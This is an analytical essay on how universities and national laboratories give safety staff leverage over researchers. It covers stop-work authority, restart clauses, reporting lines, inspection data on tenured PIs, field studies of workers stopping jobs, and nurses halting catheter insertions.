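# Giving safety staff authority over research: stop-work powers, embedded representatives, committees and reporting lines

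## Why safety staff have little leverage over researchers

Universities, government laboratories and research companies employ staff to keep research from harming the people who do it, people nearby and the environment. At an American university, most of these staff work in a central environment, health and safety (EHS) office, or "safety office" for short. They inspect laboratories, train newcomers, advise on dangerous materials and deal with outside regulators. Hospitals and banks have similar staff under other titles, and the companies that train the most capable AI models have safety teams.

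Safety staff often have lower standing than the scientists whose work they oversee. A safety officer can tell a well-known professor to keep a laboratory door closed, but whether it stays closed depends on the officer's leverage, meaning the ability to change what researchers do when they would rather not. Institutions have tried several ways to give safety staff leverage, from a formal right to halt work to a direct reporting line to the president's office. These measures are hard to judge without knowing why safety staff lack leverage. Universities are a good place to find out, because ethnographers have spent years there watching researchers obey or ignore safety staff.

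### Two hierarchies in one university

A research university is in effect two organisations, one academic and one administrative. On the academic side are the principal investigators (PIs), the scientists who head laboratories and raise the money for them. Department heads, then deans, then the university's senior leaders rank above them, but only loosely. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) describes this side as collegial and consensual, and opens with George Shultz's joke that nobody in a university is supposed to tell anyone to do anything. The administrative side, which includes the safety office, is an ordinary bureaucracy with bosses, job descriptions and specialised offices.

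On the academic side, a PI chooses the experiments, takes on the students, spends the grant and sets the group's habits. The administrative side controls the buildings, the training courses, the inspections and much of the paperwork that goes to regulators. Each side can frustrate the other. Safety staff told Huising and Silbey about PIs whose standard reply was "don't bother me", and PIs made much the same complaint about the administrative side. A PI is answerable for a broken fume hood (the ventilated cabinet that draws fumes away from the chemist) but depends on the facilities office to repair it, and that office was always behind.

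Huising and Silbey studied one university's attempt to write down who was responsible for what. Inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency had recorded more than 3,000 violations at "Eastern University", a pseudonym. The agency and the university regarded all but one as minor, but it bothered the inspectors that they could not trace a line of command from a laboratory to the university's leadership. A legal settlement gave Eastern five years to build a management system. Huising and Silbey followed the work from 2001 to 2007 and sat in on the committee that designed the system.

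After hundreds of hours of negotiation, the committee placed legal responsibility for compliance entirely on the academic side, from the PI up through department heads, deans and vice-presidents. The document describes the safety office, which had more than fifty specialists in radiation, biosafety, industrial hygiene and other fields, as a resource that can assist. The university's lawyer repeatedly said in meetings that the safety staff were a support network and should not be confused with the PIs, who had the real responsibility.

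These are one university's rules, but the reasoning behind them would apply almost anywhere. The PI decides what happens at the bench, so it would be odd to hold anyone else accountable. Prosecutors took a similar view after a technician died of burns from a 2008 accident in a UCLA laboratory, and charged the professor who ran the lab along with the university's governing board.

Knowledge of the rules and hazards rests mainly with safety staff, who make a profession of learning them. The regulations are long and differ for chemicals, pathogens and radioactive material, and learning them does not advance a scientist's career. *To Hive or to Hold* (Huising, 2015) reports that most of the radiation and biosafety staff at Eastern had master's degrees, and that all of them held or were working towards an accreditation that takes at least six years of professional experience. According to *The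 Making of a Biosafety Officer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, much of the craft is tacit and learned on the job, which makes it hard to pass on to a busy professor in a manual.

The principal investigator is often absent from the laboratory. In *From Survey to Action* (2026), a survey of 245 laboratory workers at one large American university, faculty were 40% of respondents but 72% of those who spent fewer than ten hours a week in the laboratory, which means about three in five faculty respondents spent that little time there. The numbers are self-reported and come from a single campus, but they fit a familiar pattern in which professors write grants and papers while students and technicians handle the hazards.

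### The inspection records of 236 laboratories

The rules make the PI responsible, and safety staff can mostly only advise. PIs could still take the advice. The best numbers on whether they do, and on whether rank makes a difference, come from *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, *Journal of Business Ethics*, 2022).

One study used the inspection records of a major research university in the eastern United States from 2006 to 2010. Inspectors visited each laboratory twice a year and sent its principal investigator (PI) a list of problems to fix. The records list 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories across nine departments. Tenured PIs ran 182 of the laboratories, and untenured PIs ran the other 54. The inspection team and the recording template stayed the same, so changes in either cannot explain the results.

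Basbug and colleagues measured a PI's status by tenure and power by yearly research funding. In their first models, which compare laboratories with one another, tenure alone was associated with 2.27 more violations. The difference grew to 2.91 (p < 0.05) when they controlled for the PI's age, gender, race, country of origin, years at the university, doctoral institution and publications, and for the laboratory's size, department and year. That is a big difference compared with the average of a little over four violations per laboratory per year (5,057 violations over 236 laboratories and five years), or somewhat more because some laboratories lack records for some years.

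PIs with more research funding also had more violations. The coefficient on the logarithm of research dollars was 0.66 (p below 0.05). If that is the natural logarithm, doubling a PI's funding is associated with roughly half a violation more. The association also held in a subset of 55 PIs for whom the analysis could control for how often other scientists cited their work.

A stricter test follows the same laboratory from year to year, which removes the effect of anything constant about it, such as the building or the PI's temperament. The funding result is weaker in this test, with a coefficient of 0.80, or 0.82 with publications in the model, that is significant only at p below 0.10 and not at the usual 0.05. Basbug and colleagues call the hypothesis confirmed, a stronger conclusion than this result supports. In a second version of the test, which sorts laboratories by funding percentile,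 the top quarter did have significantly more violations than the bottom half. The year-to-year models do not include tenure, so the headline tenure result rests entirely on comparing different laboratories run by different people.

The funding result could also arise because money buys more experiments, chemicals and people. Huising and Silbey describe scientists who hired more students than they had benches for, because research funding had grown faster than laboratory space. A crowded laboratory will have violations even if its PI greatly respects the safety office. The models partly account for this by controlling for laboratory size and publications, but department is their only measure of how hazardous the work was.

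The outcome measure is also crude, because an untidy bench and a faulty fume hood each add one to the count. Inspectors found more problems in tenured professors' laboratories, but nobody measured injuries, so it is unknown whether more people got hurt there.

To explain the numbers, Basbug and colleagues drew on 105 interviews with inspectors and other safety staff, some from the inspection years and some from 2017 to 2019. They did not interview the PIs, so these accounts give only the safety staff's side. Safety staff described PIs who denied that a finding concerned safety, disputed it, or delegated the problem to a student or laboratory manager and then lost interest. One PI let the same findings recur for several years because he did not think they were important, until a faculty committee intervened. Another answered an inspection with a long and rather vicious email saying that his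 laboratory had no such problems. The holder of a prestigious chair left everything to a laboratory manager, who made safety training his lowest priority.

When researchers did not comply, safety staff prodded them, explained the reasons, threatened to involve someone more senior, and sometimes gave up and fixed the problem themselves. One senior scientist, a department head, had consistently skipped his yearly online training, so a safety coordinator made an appointment and sat beside him for two hours while he went through it. He learned something about chemical waste and offered ideas about biological waste. The session was a success, but a safety office that had to do this for every professor would have little time for other work.

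Most professors do not resist safety staff, and Basbug and colleagues say that the principal investigators who did were a small part of the faculty. In *From Survey to Action*, 85% of the faculty who knew about safety audits thought them helpful, compared with 97% among laboratory staff. Leverage matters for the few who do resist, and inspection records suggest that they include some of the people a university would least like to upset.

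### The five parts of leverage

A safety officer's leverage has five parts: seeing the work, being believed, being able to halt the work, being able to escalate, and being safe from reprisal. An officer can have one of these and lack the rest. For example, the two groups of safety staff in Huising's 2015 study had the same formal powers over the same 71 laboratories at Eastern but were treated very differently.

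The health physicists looked after radioactive materials, and the biosafety officers looked after biological ones. The health physicists did everything themselves, including the dirty work of collecting waste and wiping down floors to test for contamination. The biosafety officers concentrated on expert advice and left the waste to contractors and the laboratories.

Health physicists saw more of what happened in laboratories than biosafety officers did. They were in a laboratory two or three times a month. One with 40 years at Eastern said he could sense when a group was tense and close to publishing, and he visited those laboratories more often because that was when people made mistakes. Biosafety officers came for annual inspections and training. In between, they read the laboratory's protocols, its website and scientific journals, which all make the work look much neater than it is at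 the bench. One officer was astonished to find beer in a laboratory fridge, though anyone who spends time in laboratories knows that researchers hide food and drink there despite the rules.

Safety staff gained credibility more from being present in laboratories than from their credentials. A graduate student asked a biosafety officer where to throw away a needle with both blood and radioisotopes on it, a common problem, and got a wrong answer even after several clarifying questions. The clearest example is the rule, imposed by both health physicists and biosafety officers, that researchers keep laboratory doors closed. Researchers hated it because they were constantly walking in and out with their hands full. The health physicists listened to the complaints, sympathised, and came back the next day to check. When the biosafety officers imposed the rule, researchers complained to managers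 instead. The officers had to admit that the rule was based on their professional judgment and not on any regulation, and the university dropped their version of it.

Huising argues that differences between the materials do not explain all this. They may explain some of it, because radiation safety officers can settle an argument about contamination on the spot with a Geiger counter, while biosafety officers have no instrument as quick.

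Safety advisers usually lack the power to halt work, the most direct form of leverage. Eastern's system allowed for suspending an activity and, for very serious incidents, closing a laboratory. But department committees decided how serious an incident was, and the first step for a minor one was a conversation. A chemistry professor in the design meetings pointed out that committees take time to get together, and a serious hazard may need attention at once.

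A safety officer who cannot stop the work can take the problem to someone who can. A facilities coordinator described to the design committee how this would go at Eastern. The laboratory's safety representative would go to the PI, who would say "don't bother me". The representative would return with the department's coordinator, then the department head would try, and the PI would give the same answer each time. The matter would then go to the department's safety committee, which consists largely of other professors who also do not want to be bothered. Nobody along this route clearly has both authority over the PI and the will to act. APLU, the association of American public and land-grant universities, repeats a suggestion from the National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of safety in academic chemistry, that senior safety officials could report through the university's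 research management, typically at vice-president level or higher.

Escalation also requires a record of earlier warnings. Scientists at Eastern wanted no written record of minor incidents, and they got their way. One committee member pointed out that a researcher could then receive five oral warnings from five different people and never fix anything, because nobody would know it was the same offence.

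Safety officers can lose responsibilities when researchers complain about them, even if the loss doesn't look like punishment. During Huising's fieldwork, researchers raised 13 complaints about the biosafety officers and seven about the health physicists. The health physicists settled all seven inside the laboratory. Eleven of the complaints about the biosafety officers reached managers, who already wanted to standardise the officers' work and now had a reason to. The managers took several tasks away from the officers and gave one, the disposal of contaminated needles, to the health physicists, along with extra money and staff. Any safety officer who saw this would have a reason to avoid annoying researchers.

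The health physicists stayed in favour partly by correcting problems quietly. One of them counted it as an advantage that no record existed and that nobody outside the laboratory knew. This builds trust, but it also hides any pattern of problems from people who might need to act on it. Huising measured complaints and lost tasks but not accidents, so her evidence is about which group researchers listened to and doesn't establish which group's laboratories were safer.

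The threat is more direct for junior researchers. The National Research Council notes that students and postdocs depend on their principal investigator's grants for income and training, and that worry about their careers may keep them from raising safety concerns.

The inspection records and Huising's two studies may all come from a single campus. Her two studies share the pseudonym "Eastern", and in 2013 she and Silbey wrote that Silbey was already analysing Eastern's incident records over time, which appears to be the study of 236 laboratories. The five parts are therefore best used as a checklist for examining other institutions. No single arrangement provides all five. A student safety representative, for instance, sees nearly everything that happens in the laboratory but risks the most by objecting to it.

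| Device | Part of leverage it should supply | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-work authority | Being able to halt the work | Staff have a formal right, sometimes a duty, to halt an activity they judge unsafe. |
| Laboratory safety representatives | Seeing the work | A researcher, often a student or postdoc, takes on safety duties inside their own group. |
| Department safety coordinators | Seeing the work; being believed | A paid safety professional works in the department and gets to know its people and experiments. |
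| Safety committees | Being believed; being able to halt the work | Colleagues whom a PI finds harder to ignore review the problem and can restrict or close the laboratory. |
| Reporting lines to senior leaders | Being able to escalate; being safe from reprisal | Safety staff answer to someone who outranks the PI, and the PI has no say over their pay or promotion. |

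## How stop-work authority is written: who may halt work and who may restart it

Organisations write stop-work authority as a set of clauses covering who may call a stop, how much danger justifies one, who must be told, who investigates, who may let the work resume, who settles disagreements, and what protects the person who spoke up. The clause about resuming work is easy to overlook, but if a PI can restart an experiment ten minutes after a student halts it, the student can only delay the work briefly.

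Five American policies show how much stop-work clauses vary. Two come from US Department of Energy national laboratories: the stop-work chapter in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's safety manual (Berkeley Lab, 2025) and the *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* of Jefferson Lab, an accelerator laboratory in Virginia. The other three come from universities: the University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2015, revised January 2026), Virginia Tech's *Environmental Health and Safety Policy* (2001, rewritten October 2025) and Syracuse University's *Interim Research Laboratory Safety and Accountability Policy* (April 2025). The Jefferson Lab chapter dates from 2019 and was due for review in 2022, so some details may be out of date, but a one-page policy from Jefferson Lab (2025) restates everyone's responsibility to stop dangerous activity.

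In the table, the "safety head" is the Assistant Vice President of EHS at Michigan and the Executive Director of EHS at Virginia Tech.

| Clause | University of Michigan | Berkeley Lab | Jefferson Lab | Virginia Tech | Syracuse University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may call a stop | Anyone, for their own work; faculty and staff, for anyone's work; the safety head, by formal order | Everyone, including contractors | Everyone | The safety head or a designee | The vice president for research; the safety office first, if there is an immediate threat to life and property |
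| What danger triggers it | Possible harm (own work); immediate danger (anyone's work) | Imminent danger of death, serious injury, or major harm to the environment or public safety | A condition that appears hazardous; a formal order needs imminent danger, a high risk score or a disagreement nobody can resolve | Immediate danger, significant or repeated noncompliance, or a breach of safety regulations | A "critical" violation: a hazard to people, property or the environment, or a serious breach of law or policy |
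| Who must hear of it | The PI (own work); the PI, department chair, unit safety committee and safety office (anyone's work) | Line management and the site operations centre | The division manager, then safety and operations chiefs, then the laboratory director | Those involved, their supervisor, the department head, and a vice president or dean | The vice president for research, associate dean, department chair, PI and relevant safety committee |
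| Who investigates | The safety office, with the laboratory | Division management; the safety office helps if asked | The division manager | No clause specific to stops; the safety office investigates accidents and near misses | The safety office reassesses after the chair, associate dean and PI have worked with it on a fix |
| Who may restart | The PI, unit safety committee and safety office together; the safety office verifies before anyone lifts a formal order | The division and the safety office, by consensus | The division manager, in writing | The safety head | The vice president, associate dean, chair and relevant committee, if all agree |
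| Who settles a dispute | The safety head | Nobody named; the parties must resolve differences before restart | The chief operations officer | No clause | No clause; one objection keeps the laboratory closed |
| What protects the caller | No clause for callers; deans must support reporting free of reprisal | A right to stop work "without fear of retaliation" | A site policy against retribution | No clause | No clause |

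### Halting your own work and halting someone else's

The University of Michigan distinguishes between suspending one's own work and stopping someone else's. Anyone in a laboratory, including a student or a visitor, has a "Responsibility to Suspend Work" that covers only their own work. They report the problem to the PI or the PI's delegate so that work can continue. Faculty and staff also have the much broader "Authority to Stop Work", which lets them stop anyone's activity if it presents an immediate danger. Students do not have this authority, although they do much of the hazardous work.

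In June 2025, the suspension clause in the University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* still had the heading "Ability to Suspend Work". It allowed students to suspend work but did not require them to. The newer clause makes suspension a responsibility, so a student can tell an impatient PI that the university requires the halt. However, a student who carries on under pressure now shares the blame. The trigger is also slightly narrower. The older clause applied to any safety or environmental issue that needed dealing with, while the new one applies to an issue that could cause harm. Neither version gives a student any say over a colleague's experiment.

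At the two national laboratories, everyone can halt anyone's work, and federal rules support at least part of this right. The *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) of SLAC, another of the Department of Energy's accelerator laboratories, explains that department regulations let workers decline a task if they reasonably believe it carries an imminent risk of death or serious harm to them. Workers may also stop work when they discover imminently dangerous conditions or serious hazards. SLAC also requires anyone told to stop to do so safely, even if the hazard is only a perceived one, and to discuss it afterwards with the person who gave the direction, which prevents a senior scientist from continuing to work while disputing the hazard.

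Virginia Tech gives its safety head the power to stop work. Employees and students there must report unsafe practices to their supervisor, but this helps little if the supervisor is the one behaving unsafely. Syracuse University has the most forceful enforcement measure of the five policies. Its vice president for research can close a laboratory, and the university may change the lock so that even the PI cannot get in.

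A stop-work right held by everyone and a power held by one office address different problems. When someone picks up the wrong bottle, the person at the next bench can act within seconds but may be the most junior person in the room. A vice president will not be there, but outranks the PI and can close a laboratory that has ignored its inspection reports for months, which no student could do. Michigan gives authority to both, and its department chairs and other unit leaders can also order a halt for serious or continued noncompliance.

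### How much danger is enough

Most of the policies reserve a formal stop for immediate or imminent danger. This threshold keeps people from shutting down an experiment over an untidy bench, but it also means they must be fairly sure of the danger before they call a stop. Someone who suspects a gas line is leaking but cannot prove it may well stay quiet.

The South Dakota Science and Technology Authority's *Stop Work Standard* (2026), which covers the Sanford Underground Research Facility, sets a much lower threshold for stopping work. Anyone there may stop work "regardless of severity", and the listed reasons include a change in the scope of the work and uncertainty about conditions. Michigan made a smaller change in the same direction in 2026, adding uncertainty about written procedures to the reasons students and postdocs should suspend work.

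A low threshold for stopping work becomes burdensome if every stop sets off a formal investigation. Berkeley Lab deals with this by separating a stop from a "pause". In its example, one of two people in a laboratory has a concern about what the other is doing and asks for a pause. They talk, agree that the work is safe and carry on, without involving management or the safety office. A pause takes so little effort that people might actually ask for one, but its informality also makes it easier for a PI to brush a concern aside, since a pause can end without anyone outside the room knowing.

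Jefferson Lab separates minor cases from serious ones by whether everyone agrees on how to fix the hazard. If they agree, they suspend the work until the fix is in place. If they cannot agree, the disagreement is grounds for a formal stop-work order, so a technician who fails to persuade a scientist does not have to prove that the danger is imminent.

### Restarting, appealing and staying out of trouble

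How much a stop can accomplish depends on who controls the restart. At Virginia Tech, activities resume only with the safety head's approval. Berkeley Lab requires consensus between the division and the safety office, which gives the safety office a veto. At Jefferson Lab, the division manager, who also has to get research done, issues the written authorisation. The head of safety reviews the hazard analysis and the division's safety officer advises, but neither has to approve the restart. If they object, the chief operations officer arbitrates.

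The person who called the stop usually has little say in restarting work. At Jefferson Lab the supervisor discusses the solution with whoever identified the hazard, and at Berkeley Lab the people affected receive a briefing, but neither laboratory requires the agreement of the person who called the stop. The South Dakota Science and Technology Authority comes closer to requiring it, because everyone involved must be satisfied before work resumes.

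Who investigates also matters, because the investigator supplies the facts that others use to decide. Two Berkeley Lab documents conflict on this, so a worker who read both would not know whom to expect. Under the 2025 chapter, division management investigates and the safety office may help if asked, but under the site-wide *Stop Work Policy* (2021), safety staff investigate.

SLAC has the most detailed restart procedure. After an imminent-danger stop, the supervisor updates the hazard analysis and sends a form to the department head, a safety coordinator and the chief safety officer, all of whom must agree. An associate laboratory director then authorises the restart, and the building manager gives a separate release. Anyone in the process who thinks the restart is unjustified may appeal, but the appeal goes to the same associate director and chief safety officer who approved the restart.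 SLAC also requires department heads to keep the completed forms for only 90 days, which is a short time if the aim is to notice that a group keeps having the same problem.

All these rules are weakest in protecting the people who call a stop. Berkeley Lab's policy promises a right to stop work without fear of retaliation, and Jefferson Lab's *Environment, Safety, and Health Policy* promises that people may report concerns "without any fear of retribution". Neither sentence sets a penalty for a supervisor who retaliates. Michigan's rule is weaker still, asking only that deans foster a culture free of reprisal. The safety policies at Virginia Tech and Syracuse offer no protection to a student whose report leads the university to close the PI's laboratory, though other university rules may.

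### The radiation safety officer and the chemical hygiene officer

The institution chose all of these details and can revise them. For one kind of safety officer, however, federal law determines the central one. *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* is section 35.24 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, in the part on medical uses of radioactive material. It binds the licensee, typically a hospital or clinic, but does not cover radioactive material in ordinary laboratory research.

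The licensee's management must appoint a radiation safety officer, who agrees in writing to be responsible for running the radiation protection programme. Management must put the officer's authority in writing and keep a record of it. It must also give the officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify safety problems; to initiate, recommend or provide corrective actions; to stop unsafe operations; and to verify that the corrections have been made. The current wording dates from 2018, and FindLaw's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* (2025) has the same list.

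The federal rule on hospital radiation officers is stronger than a university policy. A hospital that leaves its officer powerless breaks the rule even if nobody has been hurt. The officer may stop "unsafe" operations even if the danger is not imminent. The rule also covers the officer's time and resources, which matter because an overworked officer may never see an unsafe operation that they have the legal power to stop. The officer can delegate tasks to a deputy but not the authority itself, so management cannot claim that a junior employee is in charge.

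The rule does not define "sufficient", and it does not directly give the officer authority to restart work, although the power to verify corrections comes close. Formal power is only part of why people listen to radiation staff, as the health physicists at Eastern showed.

Chemistry laboratories have a weaker counterpart. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration's laboratory standard, *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (29 CFR 1910.1450), defines a chemical hygiene officer as an employee designated by the employer and qualified by training or experience to provide "technical guidance" on the laboratory's chemical safety plan. The definition does not give the officer power to stop work. It also lets the employer decide the officer's position in the organisation, so one university could appoint a senior official with authority to close laboratories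 and another a junior adviser.

A safety officer or a colleague at the next bench who sees a dangerous chemical experiment has only as much power to halt it as the employer has chosen to give them.

### A postdoc and a chemical that ignites in air

Suppose a postdoc at Michigan sees a colleague without protective clothing about to transfer a liquid that catches fire on contact with air. The transfer will take a minute or two. The postdoc is obviously right to shout at the colleague to stop, but the university's rules may not give her the authority to insist.

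The suspension clause in the University of Michigan policy does not help the postdoc, because it covers her own work and the transfer is her colleague's. The stop-work clause covers this kind of danger, but it gives the authority to "faculty and staff", and a postdoc may not count as staff. The University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Resolution Policy* (2023), a companion document, lists postdoctoral fellows alongside students as "trainees". Her claim to the authority is stronger if she mentors the colleague or runs the laboratory day to day, since the 2026 policy gives postdocs in those roles extra safety duties. If she only works at the next bench, her colleague would have grounds to dispute her authority to stop the transfer.

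Suppose the colleague stops and the PI comes over. The PI now has his first chance to undo the stop, by treating it as the colleague suspending their own work. Only the PI has to be told about that kind of suspension, and he can end it himself. He might do so properly, by fetching a flame-resistant coat and supervising the transfer, or he might say that everyone does it this way and tell the colleague to carry on. The policy requires the PI to file a form with the safety office after a near miss, but a PI who thinks nothing happened is unlikely to file one.

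The postdoc can prevent this by treating the halt as a formal stop and immediately telling the PI, the department chair, the unit safety committee and the safety office. The PI then cannot properly restart the work alone, because the committee and the safety office must also verify that the hazard is under control. This is a lot of procedure for a missing lab coat, and many postdocs would just have the person put one on.

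The PI can also dispute the danger. The safety head has the final word on how severe a matter is and whether work needs to stop, so the postdoc seems to prevail if the safety head agrees with her. However, that rule appears in the paragraph about orders from department chairs and other leaders, and the PI could claim that it does not apply to a postdoc's stop. He could also cite a passage added in 2026, under which the authority to make final decisions on safety "resides solely" with the person who leads the laboratory. The specific rule on disputes ought to override this general statement, but the policy does not resolve the conflict.

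He could also ignore everyone and order the transfer to go ahead. That would break the policy, but nobody from the safety office is in the room to prevent it. The head of the safety office can issue a formal order, which the whole group must obey until the office has verified the fix. (The 2025 version did not require that verification.) But the transfer takes two minutes, so the order will probably come too late. Under the University of Michigan's *U-M Research and Academic Safety Escalation Process* (2025), an inspector who finds an imminent hazard notifies the safety head, the PI or department is "asked to suspend" the activity, and the safety head checks with a senior person in the school that this has happened. Those steps might take an hour on a good day.

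If the stop holds, the PI is responsible for fixing the problem. He buys coats, revises the written procedure, retrains the group and tells the safety office that the corrections are complete. In the 2026 version, the safety office reviews the corrections and can ask for more. The PI, the unit committee and the safety office then verify the controls, and the halted work resumes. The PI cannot outvote the other two at this stage, although much of what they know about the laboratory's habits may come from him.

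His last chance comes after the restart, when he can stop insisting on the coats. The stop-work clause does not require anyone to check afterwards, so safety staff may not notice the problem until the next inspection. The postdoc will notice, but she may depend on the PI for her salary and references, and the clause does not protect her if he holds the first stop against her. If she still wants to pursue it and her department does nothing, The University Record reports that she can go directly to the university's central safety committee. That committee aims to resolve a case within sixty days.

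## How often people stop work, and what makes stopping easier

A right to stop work has no effect unless people use it, and few researchers have watched anyone decide whether to. The closest look is in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), for which Jop Havinga, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, spent three months at a water utility. He rode along with six repair crews, ten people in all, as they fixed burst mains, leaking pipes and blocked sewers.

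### Water crews who stop all the time

Some crews were a single plumber with a truck, and others were two people with an excavator. A dispatch office sent them to jobs. A crew that was not going to finish a job gave it back to the office and explained what the next crew would need.

On more than half of the days Havinga observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Single operators handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, and they gave several back after only looking at the site. Two-person crews handed over a similar share of jobs without starting them, but they finished the jobs they started. New operators talked among themselves about which jobs to hand over, because knowing this was part of being good at the work.

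The numbers are high partly because Havinga and colleagues define a stop broadly. They count every case in which a crew decided, or considered, not to finish a job at the assigned time with the usual people. That includes a plumber whose shift is about to end and a crew that doesn't want to cut off a street's water at dinner time, so "almost half" is not the share of jobs that crews thought were unsafe. Still, many of the handovers probably made the work safer, because the next crew had better tools or more people, or was less tired.

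Stopping was easy because somebody else could take the job and nobody asked for a justification. The dispatch office expected to get some jobs back because members of the public reported the faults and often described them badly. One operator told Havinga that "zero harm" was just a motto, but that people took you seriously if you stopped because you felt unsafe. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue without being punished.

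Stopping work was harder when no other crew was free to take over. If the job was also urgent, the crew carried on. Crews also disliked leaving once they had dug a hole, because they would have to fill it in or leave it open as a hazard to the public.

The company's safety checklists had much less influence. Crews had to complete a checklist before certain hazardous activities, and they were supposed to cancel the job or get special permission if they could not meet a requirement. All but one of the crews said at least one item on that day's lists was impossible. Some ticked it anyway, some left it blank and some put a cross next to it, but they all did the work in much the same way. They saw no point in handing the job over, because the next crew would face the same item.

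Havinga saw only one stop he could trace to a checklist. An operator arrived at a job and realised it was inside a rail corridor, where the rules require a railway observer. He rang the dispatch office and his supervisor to ask for one. He did not open the checklist before or after the calls, so he must have known the rule already. Unlike the checklist items that were impossible to meet, this requirement could be met with a bit of planning, and stopping meant the job would later go ahead under safer conditions.

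The study covers one company and did not measure accidents, so it is unknown whether the stops prevented any. Havinga was originally studying the company's safety management system, and went back through his notes after noticing the pattern. In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, he said that difficult stops probably exist too, but that safety researchers had overlooked a large number of easy ones.

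### Why other workers find it hard

Difficult stops are easier to find by asking people about them. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues ran ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, many of whose employers would have a written "authority to stop". They concluded that stopping is sometimes hard and depends on more than a worker's willingness. According to a summary by Havinga and colleagues, workers worried about how others would react, whether anyone would believe them, and whether they would keep their jobs. Support from managers and teammates helped, as did written policies, because a worker could point to the policy as the reason for stopping.

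*Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a master's thesis at Lund University, is based on interviews with six people with experience of dangerous industries in Western Canada. They described formal stops as counterproductive because of the bureaucracy that followed and the chance of a reprimand. In their accounts, people actually stopped unsafe work by having a quiet word with a colleague who was standing in the wrong place. Even that carried a risk, because the company's reporting system might treat the incident as a near miss. Six interviews cannot show how common this is, but it is plausible that a stop-work scheme could defeat itself by creating so much paperwork for each stop that people avoid calling one.

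The studies disagree partly because they used different methods. Someone in a focus group about stopping work is likely to remember an argument with a supervisor and forget a routine stop, such as handing over a leaking pipe. David Provan, who worked on the focus groups and hosted the podcast, points out that he and his colleagues never saw anyone decide to stop. An observer riding along with workers sees the routine stops but could easily miss a confrontation that happens once a year.

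Few laboratories have anything like the water utility's second crew. A doctoral student's experiment is usually her own, and if she stops it, nobody will finish it for her that afternoon. In some departments, one trained person could handle every transfer of chemicals that ignite in air, so a student without the right equipment or experience would have someone to call. Havinga and colleagues suggest specialised teams of this kind. This would help a student who knows she needs help, but not one whose PI insists that there is no danger.

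### A simple model of speaking up

A made-up example shows how much conflict with the PI matters. Suppose a student notices a 1-in-200 chance that an experiment will cause a $1 million loss, counting injuries as well as damage. Stopping to fix the problem would remove the risk but cost $1,000 in delay. The expected loss is $5,000 (a two-hundredth of $1 million), so stopping is worth a net $4,000.

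Stopping work may also hurt the student, because the PI might write her a weaker reference or give the next good project to someone else. If this conflict would cost her more than $4,000, she stays silent even if she gives everyone's losses the same weight as her own. Many students would give their own careers more weight than the university's losses, so a smaller personal loss would be enough to keep them silent.

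More generally, she speaks up if

q × (p × L − D) > C

where p is the chance of the accident, L is the loss it would cause, D is the cost of the delay, and C is what the conflict costs her. The remaining term, q, is the chance that the stop holds. The example assumes that it always does. If the PI would immediately overrule half of such stops, the stop is worth only $2,000 on average, but the student has the conflict either way.

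| Reform | Term it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone better equipped can take over the job | D, and also C if handovers are routine | If the delay costs $200 instead of $1,000, the stop is worth $4,800 |
| Training, or a checklist of what counts as unsafe | The student's estimate of p | A student who guesses 1 in 2,000 sees a risk of only $500 and doesn't stop; one who knows it is 1 in 200 might |
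| The safety office must approve the restart | q | If the stop always holds, instead of half the time, its worth rises from $2,000 to $4,000 |
| Protection from reprisal, or funding that the PI does not control | C | If the conflict costs her $3,000 instead of $6,000, she speaks up |
| A safety officer calls the stop on her behalf | C | The officer has the conflict, and does not need the PI's reference |

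Reducing the cost of delays achieves little in this example, because even a stop with no delay cost is worth only $5,000. A student who fears for her career needs a lower C. The water utility lowered both the delay cost and C, because handovers were quick and so routine that nobody held them against the crew.

The example also shows why people who stop work for good reasons can get a bad reputation. If students stop 200 such experiments, the university spends $200,000 on delays and avoids one $1 million accident on average. The other 199 experiments would have gone fine, as each PI could fairly complain. A student who is right to stop will therefore nearly always look wrong afterwards, so the university would have to support people who stop work even when the stop turns out to have been a mistake. Havinga and colleagues cite the safety researcher David Woods, who argues that organisations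 should do this.

Many stop-work policies would not cover this stop, even though it is worth four times what it costs. Formal stops often require "imminent danger", and a 1-in-200 chance hardly qualifies. The low-threshold pause at Berkeley Lab suits this kind of risk much better.

In the model, stopping work removes the risk entirely. This overstates the benefit, because the experiment usually still has to happen. If the student comes back the next morning with the same equipment and procedure, the $5,000 risk is still there and the delay has achieved nothing. The water crews understood this, so they ignored checklist items that no crew could meet.

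### Nurses who can stop a doctor

Hospitals have tested something close to a student stopping a PI. Doctors often give intensive care patients a central line, a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria that get in along the tube can cause a bloodstream infection, which may kill the patient. The precautions are simple: doctors should wash their hands, cover themselves and the patient with sterile barriers, and clean the skin with the right antiseptic. But they didn't always do so, and the nurse beside them could see it.

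*Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes how a surgical intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore had nurses enforce its guidelines for inserting catheters. For two weeks in late 2001, nurses watched doctors insert catheters and filled in a checklist without the doctors knowing. The doctors followed all the guidelines in 62% of 26 procedures. The unit then told the doctors about the checklist and gave nurses the power to stop a procedure, except in an emergency, if they saw a violation. If the doctor still did not correct it, the nurse was to page the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the unit.

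Nurses intervened in 12 of the 38 procedures in the first month, or 32%. Doctors had previously broken the guidelines in 38% of procedures, so the nurses seem to have missed few violations, though the numbers are small and doctors may have behaved better once they knew about the checklist. Nurses also told the researchers that they felt more comfortable stepping in because everyone now expected them to and doctors were less likely to react unpleasantly, which means the rule reduced C in the model.

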